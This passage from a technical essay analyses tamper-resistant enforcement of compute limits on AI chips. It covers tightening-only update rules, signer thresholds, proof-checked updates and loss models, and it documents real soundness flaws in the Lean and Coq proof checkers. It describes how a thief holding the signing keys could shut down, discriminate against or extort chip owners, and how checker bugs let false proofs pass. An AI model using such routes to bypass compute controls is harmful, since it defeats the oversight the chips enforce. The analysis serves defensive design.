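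A designer can reduce this problem by including time in the history. "No run above 10^25 operations before 1 March" removes some permitted histories and adds none, so it counts as a tightening, but from 1 March the chip again permits any larger runs that its other rules allow. If the device accepts only restrictions that end within ninety days, the effects of the typing error last ninety days at most. A thief would have to keep control of the keys and keep signing new restrictions to make a shutdown last.

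But restrictions that address a real danger would expire too, unless the signers renewed them, and any group large enough to block an update could block the renewal. End dates also depend on the same tamper-proof clock as waiting periods.

### The band between baseline and ceiling

An authority that can only tighten can still set the limit to zero unless the device has a baseline. If B is the set of histories in the baseline, the device must satisfy

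B ⊆ A(t) ⊆ A(0)

after every update. The factory rule is the ceiling and the baseline is the floor.

The device can guarantee both by construction. Let R₁ to Rₜ be the sets of histories that the added checkers accept, and choose B within A(0). The device permits a history if it lies in B, or if the factory checker and all the added checkers accept it:

A(t) = B ∪ (A(0) ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₜ).

A new checker can shrink only the part in brackets. The union of two safety properties is also a safety property, so a rule with an added baseline stays in the class that Schneider's theorem allows.

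Suppose the baseline protects all runs below 10^23 operations, and a thief gains control of the update authority. The thief can lower the limit from 10^26 to 10^23 and remove every evaluator from the list. A cluster of ten thousand chips would then reach the limit in less than three hours instead of about four months. The chips could still train small models, but they could no longer be used for frontier training.

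The thief can treat owners differently. A new checker could refuse large runs only on chips with a competitor's serial numbers. The thief could also remove every evaluator except one it controls, and so decide who may train a large model. Both changes are valid tightenings that respect the baseline, because the inequality limits how much the authority can take away but not from whom.

End dates make extortion easier. A thief who can impose only permanent restrictions can threaten owners beforehand, but owners have no reason to pay once a restriction is in place, because nobody can lift it. If restrictions expire unless renewed, owners can pay the thief to let one lapse.

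If the baseline were raised to 10^25, a thief could cut the limit by at most a factor of ten, but an honest authority could not restrict runs of 10^24 operations if they turned out to be dangerous.

### Shrinking the rule or shrinking the choice of rules

Tightening shrinks A(t), the set of histories that the device permits now. The irreversible promises that Dalrymple wants shrink a different set, P(t), which contains the policies that the device will still accept in future. The rule for promises is

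P(t+1) ⊆ P(t),

and the policy in force must always belong to P(t).

In a tightening-only device without a baseline, P(t) contains every policy that permits nothing outside A(t). It shrinks with each tightening, but it always includes the policy that forbids everything, so owners never become safer from a shutdown. To protect them, the device must rule out future policies that forbid certain uses. A factory baseline does this from the first day by excluding every policy that forbids any part of B. Dalrymple's version would let the authority add such protection later.

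In the following example, the signers can raise and lower the limit on uncertified runs, while their promises only reduce their choices.

| Event | Limit in force | Limits the signers can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip leaves the factory | 10^26 | Any |
| Promise never to restrict runs below 10^23 | 10^26 | 10^23 or higher |
| Update lowers the limit | 10^25 | 10^23 or higher |
| Promise never to set a limit above 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^23 to 10^26 |
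| Update raises the limit | 10^26 | 10^23 to 10^26 |
| Promise never to restrict runs below 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^25 to 10^26 |

Before the second promise, the signers could raise the limit to 10^27. A one-way rule for policies therefore protects the public from loosening only if someone promises that the policies won't be loosened.

The device should refuse any promise that rules out the current policy. Otherwise the signers could promise never to restrict runs below 10^24 and never to set a limit above 10^23, and no policy would satisfy both.

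### Proving that an update tightens the rule

A device that only adds checkers never has to compare rules, but one that replaces an old rule must verify that the new rule implies the old one, meaning that the old rule permits every history the new one permits. This is as easy for lists of evaluators as for thresholds, because the device only has to check that every name on the new list is also on the old one.

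The device can also check updates to some rules that depend on what a program has already done. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A monitor for this rule needs two states, one for before the program reads a file and one for after. If the old rule has m states, the new one has n, and each step leads to a single next state, the device examines at most m × n pairs of states. It looks for a reachable pair in which the new rule allows a step that the old one refuses.

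If the rules can be arbitrary programs, no method can always tell whether an update loosens them. Suppose the old rule forbids some action X completely. For any program Q, an update could install a new checker that agrees with the old rule on everything except X. At the n-th request for X, the new checker runs Q for n steps and permits X only if Q has finished by then. The update therefore loosens the rule if Q eventually finishes and leaves it unchanged if Q runs forever. A device that could always tell whether an update loosens the rule could also tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

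A real chip has finite memory, so in principle a device could try every state. But a single megabyte has about 2^8,000,000 possible states, which is too many to try in practice.

The sender of the update can instead do the hard work of proving that the old rule permits every history the new rule permits, and include that proof in the update. The device only checks the proof's steps, which is a mechanical task. Ciliberto and colleagues trace this approach to proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997 for programs that arrive with a proof of their own safety. Such a device will refuse some genuine tightenings because nobody has found a proof, but it will not accept a loosening if its proof checker is correct.

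The device still needs to require signatures on rule updates, even when an update comes with a proof that it only tightens the rules. A rule that forbids everything implies every other rule, and the proof takes one line, so a stranger could shut the device down if it accepted any proven tightening from anyone.

Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues (2026), in *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification*, built a working prototype for industrial devices. They extended SUIT, an internet standard for firmware updates, so that each update carries proofs about the new firmware. A device rejects the update if any proof fails. They wanted to protect devices even from an attacker with a valid signing key, and note that keys belonging to Nvidia, Samsung and MSI have leaked in recent years.

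They tested the prototype on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small computer with 2 gigabytes of memory. The proofs in the smallest package took 5.9 seconds to check, and those in the largest took 341 seconds. Some proofs grew very quickly with the size of the code. The proof for a function with 8 blocks of code was 418 kilobytes, while the proof for one with 64 blocks was 104 megabytes. The computer ran out of memory on the larger proof and could not check it within ten minutes.

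Six minutes would hardly matter for a monthly update, but it would take up more than half of Dalrymple's ten-minute cycle. Tacchella and colleagues suggest sending oversized proofs to a trusted server for checking. For an AI chip, this would partly defeat the purpose, because whoever ran the server could approve false proofs.

Their proofs also establish less than a tightening-only chip would need. One kind shows that an update leaves the control flow (which blocks of code can follow which) unchanged. Tacchella and colleagues describe a programmer changing the condition that a program tests without altering the control flow. Raising a chip's limit from 10^26 to 10^27 could likewise leave the control flow unchanged, so an update that loosened the rule could carry a valid proof of this kind.

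A proof must also be about the update it comes with. Tacchella and colleagues warn that a firmware author could attach a correct proof that has nothing to do with the update, so they have a separate party generate and sign the proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock avoids this problem by generating the statement that must be proved. An AI chip could do the same, since it already stores the old rule and receives the new one with the update. It would then accept only a proof that this new rule implies the stored one.

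### Replacing the proof checker

All of this relies on the program that checks the proofs, and that program may also need replacing, for instance with one that accepts shorter proofs. Milawa, a theorem prover written by Jared Davis, shows how to do this safely. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes it as a small kernel extended in stages.

Milawa's original checker accepts only very small logical steps. A second checker accepts larger ones, but Milawa switches to it only after checking a proof that the original could also prove every formula the second accepts. The second checker then verifies the third in the same way, and so on. The last one is a full theorem prover that can search for proofs. The proofs for the whole series contain about 13,000 theorems and fill 8 gigabytes.

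This is the same tightening rule, applied to theorems instead of histories. A later checker can accept only theorems that the original could have accepted, but the proofs become shorter, which would help a chip that cannot hold a 104-megabyte proof.

Logical systems have trouble proving their own reliability, so this seems impossible at first. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies the problem for AI agents that build similar agents. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some logical system T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same standard.

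1. The agent can prove that its successor will act only if T proves the action safe.
2. It wants to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe.
3. For that, it must prove in T that whatever T proves about safety is true.

Löb's theorem blocks the third step. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. So T can prove its own reliability on a statement only if it can prove that statement. If it proved its reliability on every statement, it would also prove false ones such as 0 = 1. An agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system than T, but that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less.

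In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch results for such agents. But a device that only accepts or rejects proofs needs another solution.

Milawa avoids the obstacle by requiring a weaker condition. Here □φ means that the original checker accepts some proof of φ, and □′φ means the same for the new checker. The agent in the example needs □φ → φ, which says that proven statements are true. Milawa needs only □′φ → □φ, which says that if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, the original checker accepts one too. Someone who writes a new checker can prove this without considering whether φ is true, by showing how to expand each large step into small ones, much as multiplication of whole numbers can be expanded into repeated addition.

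Somebody therefore has to establish from outside that the original checker is reliable. Myreen and Davis, in a companion paper with the same title, used a separate theorem prover called HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel, 2,000 lines of Lisp code, follows that logic. They then combined this with an earlier proof about the software that runs Lisp programs, so the result extends down to the machine code, but not to the processor that executes it.

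If the original checker is unsound, Milawa's requirement gives no protection. Suppose a bug lets the checker accept a proof that 0 = 1. Every statement follows from 0 = 1, so the original checker can accept a proof of anything, and any new checker meets the requirement. An attacker who knew about the bug and had the signers' keys could install a checker that accepts every update, including ones that loosen the safety rule.

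The signers could also install a corrected checker, since it would accept fewer proofs than the faulty one. But the accompanying proof would be worthless as evidence, because the faulty checker would also accept a proof for the attacker's version. Only the signatures would then distinguish a repair from an attack, as on a device that doesn't require proofs. If the original checker is instead too strict, and rejects valid reasoning that it has no other way to reproduce, the requirement prevents any repair, because the corrected checker would accept theorems that the original cannot prove.

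## Models of error, capture and delay

Even if a device can verify that an update only tightens its rule, its designer still has to decide whether to allow updates at all. The right choice depends on how often checkers turn out to be faulty, how often somebody captures an update authority, and how much harm each event does. Nobody has measured these for AI chips, but a small model can still show how large one risk has to be before it outweighs the other.

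### Flaws against capture

The model has six inputs. The units of harm are arbitrary, because only the ratio between the two kinds of harm matters.

| Input | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| f | Yearly chance that a serious flaw comes to light | 0.1 |
| h | Harm per year while the flaw stays open | 10 |
| R | Years needed to replace the fleet | 4 |
| r | Years needed to patch it | 0.25 |
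| c | Yearly chance of capture | 0.01 |
| H | Total harm from one capture | Unknown |

On a fixed device, a flaw stays open until the owner replaces the hardware, so the expected loss is fhR a year. On an updatable device the flaw stays open only until the patch arrives, but capture adds a loss of its own, and the total is fhr + cH. Harm done before anybody discovers the flaw is the same in both designs and drops out. The fixed device is therefore better when

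cH > fh(R − r).

With the example values, the fixed device loses 4 units a year and the updatable one loses 0.25 + 0.01H. The fixed device is better only if H exceeds 375. An open flaw does 10 units of harm a year, so one capture would have to do as much harm as a flaw left open for 37.5 years.

| Change to one input | Fixed is better if H exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 375 |
| Flaws are ten times rarer (f = 0.01) | 37.5 |
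| Capture is ten times rarer (c = 0.001) | 3,750 |
| Replacement takes 7.9 years | 765 |
| Patching takes a year | 300 |
| Patching takes a week | 398 |

Patching time hardly matters once it is much shorter than the replacement time. Petrie and Aarne give a rough estimate for R of 3.7 to 7.9 years, and a designer can influence r by choosing how long licences last. Researchers have counted flaws in comparable components, which gives some idea of f. There is very little evidence for the values of c, h and H. If f and c could each be ten times higher or lower than in the example, the break-even value of H could be anywhere from 3.75 to 37,500.

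The model also treats flaws and captures as separate events, although a flaw in the code that checks signatures could let a thief in. Accounting for this would strengthen the case for fixed devices. The model holds h constant too, although an unpatched flaw would probably do more harm each year as more people learned to use it. Letting h grow would strengthen the case for updatable devices.

### Splitting the authority

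Under k-of-n approval, k corrupt signers can capture the device and n − k + 1 absent ones can block a repair. Suppose each of the n signers is corrupt with probability p and absent with probability q, independently of the others. Writing C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i signers out of n, the two probabilities are

capture = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

blocked = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n − k + 1 to n.

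The table applies them to five signers with p = q = 0.1. Its last column assumes that corrupt signers also refuse to sign repairs, so each signer is unavailable with probability 0.2.

| Signatures needed | Capture | Repair blocked by absence | Repair blocked by absence or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 67% |

The last column is more realistic if a signer benefits from the flaw, as would the state with a secret bypass that Aarne and Petrie worry about.

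These probabilities can go into the loss model if the 10 per cent chances are yearly ones. A blocked repair leaves owners waiting for new hardware, as they would with a fixed device, so the expected loss becomes

capture × H + fh × [r + blocked × (R − r)].

Counting only absences, 4-of-5 approval has the lowest loss when H is between about 34 and 2,700. Above that, 5-of-5 is best until H passes roughly 221,000, when a fixed device becomes better. If the device instead relied on a single signer, with the same chances of being corrupt or absent as each of the five, a fixed device would have the lower loss once H passed 34. On these numbers, splitting the authority seems to almost solve the problem of capture.

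Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, treat the same trade-off for a person guarding money. They write τ for the fraction of signatures required. The owner can gather enough signatures with probability 1 − aτ²/2, and a thief can with probability 1 − bτ²/2, so a and b measure how quickly a higher threshold shuts each of them out. The loss is the full sum if the owner is locked out and half of it, on average, if both can sign. The best threshold is then

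τ* = √((b − a) / ab).

With a = 1 and b = 2.5 this gives 0.77, or about four signatures out of five. Making keys harder to steal raises b and therefore the best threshold, because extra signatures are worth more when they obstruct the thief and not the owner. Ray and Saraswathi also let the threshold change with time. If owners gradually lose keys, the threshold should usually fall in later years, unless thieves gain access much faster than owners lose it. An AI chip that outlives some of its signers has the same problem. But in Bitcoin a theft or a lock-out costs the owner at most the value of the coins, whereas capturing every AI chip could do far more harm than a failed repair, which is a reason for a higher threshold than Ray and Saraswathi's.

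Requiring approval from any k of n keys isn't always the best rule. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) assigns each key separate probabilities of loss, leakage and theft, and searches for the rule that fails least often. In one example, adding two easily lost keys to a wallet that needed both of its original keys cut the chance of failure from 2 per cent to 0.6 per cent. A chip designer could similarly keep some signing keys in vaults, where they are hard to steal but easy to lose, and give them a different role from the keys in daily use.

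### When signers fail together

All of this assumes that signers fail independently. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) proves that the capture formula is an upper bound for a group of validators if attackers compromise each one independently and honest validators never sign a false claim. The bound does not cover shared errors or honest signers who are deceived. For example, five governments might all approve a malicious update because they relied on the same laboratory to review it.

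Safety engineers account for this with a simple model called the beta-factor model. As a handbook by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes it, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) calls the model the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Applied to signers, the model splits p into βp for shared causes and (1 − β)p for independent ones. The chance of capture cannot fall below βp, however many signatures the device requires, because a shared cause corrupts every signer.

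With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, that floor is 1 per cent.

| Signatures needed | Capture if signers are independent | Capture if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 1.03% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

Going from four signatures to five now gains almost nothing, but it still raises the chance of a blocked repair from 8 to 41 per cent. Shared failures have an even larger effect on the choice between fixed and updatable devices. The fixed device was the better choice only above an H of 221,000 when signers were independent, but it is better above about 334 when they share one failure in ten (β = 0.1). That threshold is close to the 375 of the original example, where the whole authority had a 1 per cent chance of capture, so five such signers are hardly safer than one quite careful signer.

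Nobody knows β for the signers of an AI chip. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which covers digital control systems in nuclear plants, uses a scoring scheme that gives β values from 0.001 to 0.3. With p = 0.1, the floor is then between 0.01 and 3 per cent. But the scheme was made for equipment that breaks by accident, and an attacker will deliberately look for a weakness the signers share.

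The beta factor is also crude because it covers only single failures and total failure. If three of five signers kept their keys in devices from the same supplier, a flaw in those devices would defeat 3-of-5 approval but not 4-of-5. The NRC's own plant models use the more detailed alpha-factor model, which gives separate probabilities for two components failing together, three failing together, and so on. Engineers calculate these probabilities from records of past failures, but no comparable record exists for governments that hold firmware keys.

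### Buterin's model of proof systems and councils

Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, applied the same binomial arithmetic to a choice much like the one between fixed and updatable checkers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the public blockchain Ethereum, writes about rollups, which process transactions outside Ethereum and report the results to it. A proof system checks the reports. Many rollups also have a security council, a group of keyholders who can overrule the proof system if it goes wrong.

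He assumes that each council member has an independent 10 per cent chance of being "broken", and that a broken member both signs wrong things and fails to sign right ones. Let x be the chance that the proof system fails.

| Stage | Power of the council | Chance that the rollup fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any 4 of 7 members can overrule the proof system | 0.27% |
| 1 | Any 6 of 8 members can overrule it | 3.81% × x + 0.0023% |
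| 2 | None | x |

A stage 0 rollup fails when four members break, even if the proof system works. A stage 1 rollup fails if the proof system fails while at least three members are broken (the 3.81 per cent), which leaves too few to correct it, or if six members break (the 0.0023 per cent) and force a wrong answer by themselves. A stage 2 rollup's security depends entirely on the proof system.

The best choice changes at the values of x where the formulas for two stages are equal. Stage 1 is safer than stage 0 when x is below about 7.1 per cent, and stage 2 is safer than stage 1 only when x is below 0.0024 per cent, or about one chance in 41,000. Most new software probably falls between those two values, where the best arrangement is stage 1, a checker that a large majority can overrule. Buterin concludes that stage 0 is almost never justified and that moving to stage 2 too early is a mistake,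 especially if the move takes effort away from improving the proof system.

He calls the assumptions very imperfect. Council members can collude, or the same attack can hit them all, and he thinks this makes stages 1 and 2 look better than his chart suggests. For stage 2, with β = 0.1, removing the council becomes the safer choice once x is below about 1 per cent instead of 0.0024 per cent, a threshold more than 400 times as high.

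His other correction concerns the proof system. *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, a proposal he links to, combines three different proof systems. Two of them can finalise a result immediately if both approve it. If only one of those two approves, the result waits seven days and also needs the support of the third. If each system fails independently with probability x, the probability that two of the three fail together is about 3x². The combination is then safer than a stage 1 council if each system's failure rate is below 0.28 per cent, rather than 0.0024 per cent. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) likewise recommends at least two independent implementations, because a single one creates correlated risk. An AI chip could also carry three checkers, but they would all enforce the same specification, so none of them would catch an error in it.

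L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a guide by an organisation that rates rollups, reproduces Buterin's chart with a warning that the probabilities are subjective. It adds that a team can easily launch a very unsafe stage 2 project, since the stages measure how much control people have given up, not the quality of the code. Buterin also attaches no period to the 10 per cent or to x, and he counts every failure as equally bad. A chip designer applying the model to hardware would have to add a time period and a measure of severity, because a flaw that lasts four years and a captured authority that can rewrite every chip's rules would do different amounts of harm.

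### The cost of waiting

A waiting period delays repairs as well as bad changes. Suppose the signers publish a fix today, it takes effect after D days, and attackers learn from it where the flaw is. If exploitation is equally likely to begin on any day when it hasn't begun already, and takes T days on average, the chance that it begins before the fix takes effect is

1 − exp(−D/T).

With T = 60 days, a 7-day wait gives attackers an 11 per cent chance and a 30-day wait gives them 39 per cent. The 90 days in the earlier example of a chip with several signers would give them 78 per cent.

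Sixty days was once a fair value of T for ordinary software. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average time to exploitation of 63 days for 2018. For 2025, Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the average at an estimated minus seven days, so attackers typically begin before a patch is available. The formula is meaningless for a negative T. When attackers are already using a flaw, waiting prolongs the harm, and with h = 10 each thirty-day wait adds about 0.8 units.

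The shape of the curve is also doubtful, because short waits are riskier than the formula implies. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measured the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. The mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days, and the median from 8.5 to 5.0. If the formula held with T = 28.5, only 16 per cent of these flaws would reach the list within five days, but half of them did.

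Those figures cover only flaws that somebody exploited, which Rapid7, a security company, puts at 0.8 per cent of those disclosed. The average flaw is therefore far less dangerous than the figures imply. But a flaw that removes an AI chip's limits is probably more dangerous than average, because the people with the most to gain from exploiting it already own the chips.

### Tighten at once, loosen after a wait

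The effect of a delay depends on whether the change tightens or loosens the safety rule. Suppose that harm comes only from devices that permit too much. Delaying a tightening then leaves devices too permissive for longer and protects nobody, because even a thief can do no harm by tightening the rule. Delaying a loosening holds up some useful work, but it gives outsiders a chance to stop a captured authority before it removes the rule. Under that assumption, the best policy is to let tightenings take effect at once and delay every loosening.

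Buterin similarly proposes making it faster and easier to stop an action than to permit one. Critics of stage 1 had told him that six of eight members might not sign quickly enough in an emergency. He answered that any single member could have the power to delay withdrawals for one or two weeks while the others gather.

Now suppose a thief takes the keys and lowers the limit on every chip to the baseline, or to zero if there is none. Under the asymmetric rule, this tightening takes effect immediately, but restoring the old limit is a loosening and has to wait. If the wait is thirty days, the chips stay restricted and work is lost for a month, even if the honest signers recover the keys within an hour. The rule also delays honest corrections, because a checker that wrongly refuses harmless jobs can be repaired only by loosening it.

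Suppose outsiders need ten days on average to recognise a hostile loosening, and their detection times follow the same kind of curve as exploitation times. They would catch half of such changes within a 7-day wait, 95 per cent within 30 days, and nearly all within 90 days. Extending the wait from 30 to 90 days would therefore let them catch about five percentage points more hostile loosenings, but it would triple the time that a hostile tightening lasts.

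Designers can limit the damage by making restrictions that take effect immediately temporary. L2BEAT requires that emergency pauses either expire, with a cooldown before the next one, or end when a minority of the council decides to end them. Without a cooldown, somebody could renew the pause forever. If a pause lasts 7 days and the cooldown 21, a thief can keep the chips restricted for at most a quarter of the time. But a real flaw discovered just after a pause ends would stay open for up to 21 days, which by the formula with T = 60 gives attackers a 30 per cent chance of exploiting it.

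Another option is to let the signers undo a recent tightening immediately, as long as they restore exactly the previous rule. That would end the thief's shutdown within the hour. But it would also let a thief reopen any hole the signers had just closed, which is the danger the waiting period was supposed to remove.

The number of signatures an emergency restriction needs matters just as much. If any one of Buterin's eight members can impose a delay, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being broken, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one of them is broken. That risk is tolerable for a one-week delay in withdrawing money, but probably not for a restriction that halts every large AI chip in the world, unless the restriction is short and leaves a generous baseline in place. Permanent tightenings should then wait as long as loosenings do.

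### Models with data in them

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, come closest to filling such a model with real numbers. They compare ways of stopping attacks on blockchain systems by adding up three costs: a standing cost of having somebody with the power to intervene, the damage done before that person acts, and the disruption that the intervention causes to bystanders. In symbols, the expected cost of an arrangement m is

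standing cost(m) + Σ chance of event × [time(m) × damage per hour + disruption(m)],

summed over the possible events. The time term plays the part of R and r, and the standing cost takes the place of cH. The disruption term has no counterpart in the simpler model, although a patch that halts thousands of chips while they restart would have such a cost.

Elem and Talmon had 705 recorded incidents for estimating damage. Fewer than 50 of them account for about 80 per cent of the losses that an intervention might have reduced. With losses this uneven, one more large incident can greatly change averages of past losses, such as h and H. Elem and Talmon fit a power law with an exponent of about 1.33 and cite a statistical test with p < 0.001 to confirm it. A value that low normally counts against the fitted curve, so the exponent is less trustworthy than the finding that a few incidents account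 for most of the losses.

The capture side has much weaker support. Elem and Talmon calculate the standing cost from a system's market value, a discount for the power to intervene, and the approval scores a program gave to 271 online posts. This measures how much people dislike the power but doesn't estimate how often anyone abuses it. Their model has no measured c, even though they had hundreds of incidents to draw on.

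Without measured inputs, a designer cannot use a model to decide between a fixed device and an updatable one, but can use it to rule out some bad choices. Adding a fifth signature that leaves capture at 1 per cent and raises blocked repairs from 8 to 41 per cent is a bad choice unless H is enormous, and a wait during which nobody has the power to object only helps attackers. A model can also show which facts are worth finding out. Cutting the patching time from three months to a week raises the break-even value of H from 375 to 398, while discovering that five supposedly independent signers share a tenth of their failures lowers it from 221,000 to 334. A designer with a limited budget should therefore investigate who supplies the signers' key-storage devices before paying for faster patches.

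## How often specifications, checkers and chips turn out to be wrong

The loss model used 10 per cent as an example value for the yearly chance of discovering a serious flaw. The break-even harm of a capture rises in proportion to that chance. Error counts from existing systems give some idea of the real figure, although nearly all of those systems are much larger than the checker in an enforcement device.

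### Specifications and the code around them

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three programs that came with machine-checked proofs of correctness. The programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of the same data consistent across several computers. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code, writing tests, and running the programs with simulated network and disk faults.

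| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols that the developers had proved correct | 0 | None |
| Specifications | 2 | A test looked at the wrong variable, so it always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as correct |
| Code that connects the program to its network, disk and memory | 11 | A server lost data if it crashed while saving |

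IronFleet's specification left out the requirement that a server carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew the specification didn't cover this, and added a comment to the source code.

The AI chip's specification could easily have a similar gap. Suppose it requires a valid certificate for any run above 10^26 operations but doesn't limit each certificate to one run. A developer could then reuse one certificate for every later model, and the proof that the chip meets its specification would still be correct.

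The eleven bugs in connecting code would correspond to errors in the chip's code for unpacking certificates or collecting counts from other chips before passing them to the checker. Nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang. On an enforcement device, a crash or hang would more often stop permitted work than allow a forbidden run. A small device should also have fewer bugs in its connecting code, since it needs no file system and handles few kinds of message. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had none of the eleven bugs.

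Three research prototypes are too few to give a rate, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed. But *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) also found several errors in the specifications of code that had already passed verification. Some of the faulty checks were in places the program could never reach, so they passed whatever the code did. Measuring which lines the verification covered did not reliably expose these errors, and some lasted for years.

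*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports errors in both the code and the formal specification of a platform for shared online services. Engineers had already tested the software extensively, but they first noticed many bugs while writing the specification. They also had to correct safety violations that existed only in the specification. Checking the specification alone could not find some of the bugs in the code, so the engineers found those by comparing recorded runs of the software with what the specification allowed.

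Such errors can take a long time to surface. EPaxos, a method for keeping computers in agreement, was published with a formal specification and a handwritten safety proof, but researchers found a safety bug in it several years later, according to *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021). A chip with a similar error burned in could be in data centres worldwide before anyone found the error.

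Designers can lower the risk before manufacture by deliberately breaking the device's code and seeing whether it then fails verification, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. They can also reuse specifications that other people have examined, such as the reviewed templates that Ciliberto and colleagues propose for common kinds of contract. Ciliberto and colleagues also point out that language models can now translate statements in ordinary language into formal ones. This makes specifications easier to write, but somebody still has to notice what the original statement left out.

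### Flaws in proof checkers

A device that accepts proofs depends on the program that checks them. Most mathematicians and engineers who write formal proofs use a proof assistant, in which a relatively small core called the kernel decides whether each proof is valid. A soundness bug in the kernel lets it accept a proof of a false statement.

The public list of critical bugs in Coq, a widely used proof assistant now called Rocq, shows an average of about one found per year since version 8.0. Taken at face value, that rate would raise the model's yearly chance of a flaw from 0.1 to about 1, and the break-even harm of a capture from 375 to 3,750.

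The list also includes bugs that remain unfixed. VulnCheck, which tracks software vulnerabilities, describes one that lets a proof of a false statement pass Rocq's own audit of the proof's assumptions, although a separate checker called coqchk rejects the file. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records a different soundness flaw, reported on 24 August 2026, that the Fedora operating system closed with a new version 43 days later.

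Lean, a newer proof assistant, at first seemed to have avoided the problem. Its designers kept the kernel simple, partly because of Coq's troubles, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Lean 4 added features to the kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a second checker for Lean, concludes that trying hard to avoid an earlier system's known mistakes is not enough.

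Then, between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness flaws. AI systems helped to find at least five of them:

- Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as Lean (2026) reported in the notes to version 4.32.1.
- Ramana Kumar, working with AI assistance, published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that the kernel accepted.
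- Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more that he had found with the company's internal models.

Three of the eight flaws matter less for an enforcement device. According to Lean's notes to version 4.33.0, some flaws work only if the attacker's program runs in the same process as the kernel, and a well-designed device would not allow that. A proof sent from outside, which is what an enforcement device would receive, could trigger the other five.

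People had better tools for searching the kernel in July 2026, and they may have been clearing a backlog of flaws that had built up over years. The kernel probably didn't get much worse that month, so the eight flaws shouldn't be read as a monthly rate. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* mentions a similar hypothesis from Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Kumar's flaw. Another checker had needed a repair only a week earlier, and he suggested that the two discoveries came so close together because strong models had become available.

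The chance that someone finds a flaw therefore depends on who is looking as well as on the checker. A burned-in checker has to withstand every search tool that appears during its life, including tools much better than those its reviewers had. But designers can run today's tools on a checker before they manufacture it, and a checker that survives such a search is probably safer than one that people reviewed by hand. Which effect is larger depends on how much further the tools improve after the chip is sold.

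Updatable software also made these flaws much less costly. The developers pushed a fix for Kumar's flaw one hour after receiving the report.

### Making the checker smaller

The five flaws that a proof from outside could trigger were in parts of Lean that a device might not need.

| Fix released in 2026 | What went wrong | Would nanoda, an independent checker, have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on unused parameters of certain nested types | Yes, in its latest version |
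| 10 August | The kernel did not recognise some expressions that might stand for propositions | Yes |
| 21 August | Stored answers made the kernel's next answer depend on the order of earlier questions | Yes |
| 21 August | The kernel treated a malformed expression as a non-proposition when it should have rejected it | No |
| 21 August | A counter in the software beneath the kernel overflowed and corrupted memory | Yes |

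Mathematicians want nested types and fast comparisons because they work with enormous proofs. A device that only checks whether one rule implies another could use a simpler logic and recompute answers instead of storing them. Milawa's 2,000-line kernel shows how small a checker can be. But a simpler logic usually makes proofs longer, and a device with little memory may not be able to check them.

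A small kernel also needs other software to run. The overflow could lead to a false proof only on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, but a burned-in checker could have an equivalent flaw at a much lower limit. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, older versions of GMP, an outside arithmetic library, also contain bugs that can make Lean produce incorrect results.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another flaw outside the kernel, in Lean's code for cutting up strings. The flaw caused Lean to mark a meaningless few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The security company found it while using GPT-5.6 for code review.

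### Adding a second checker

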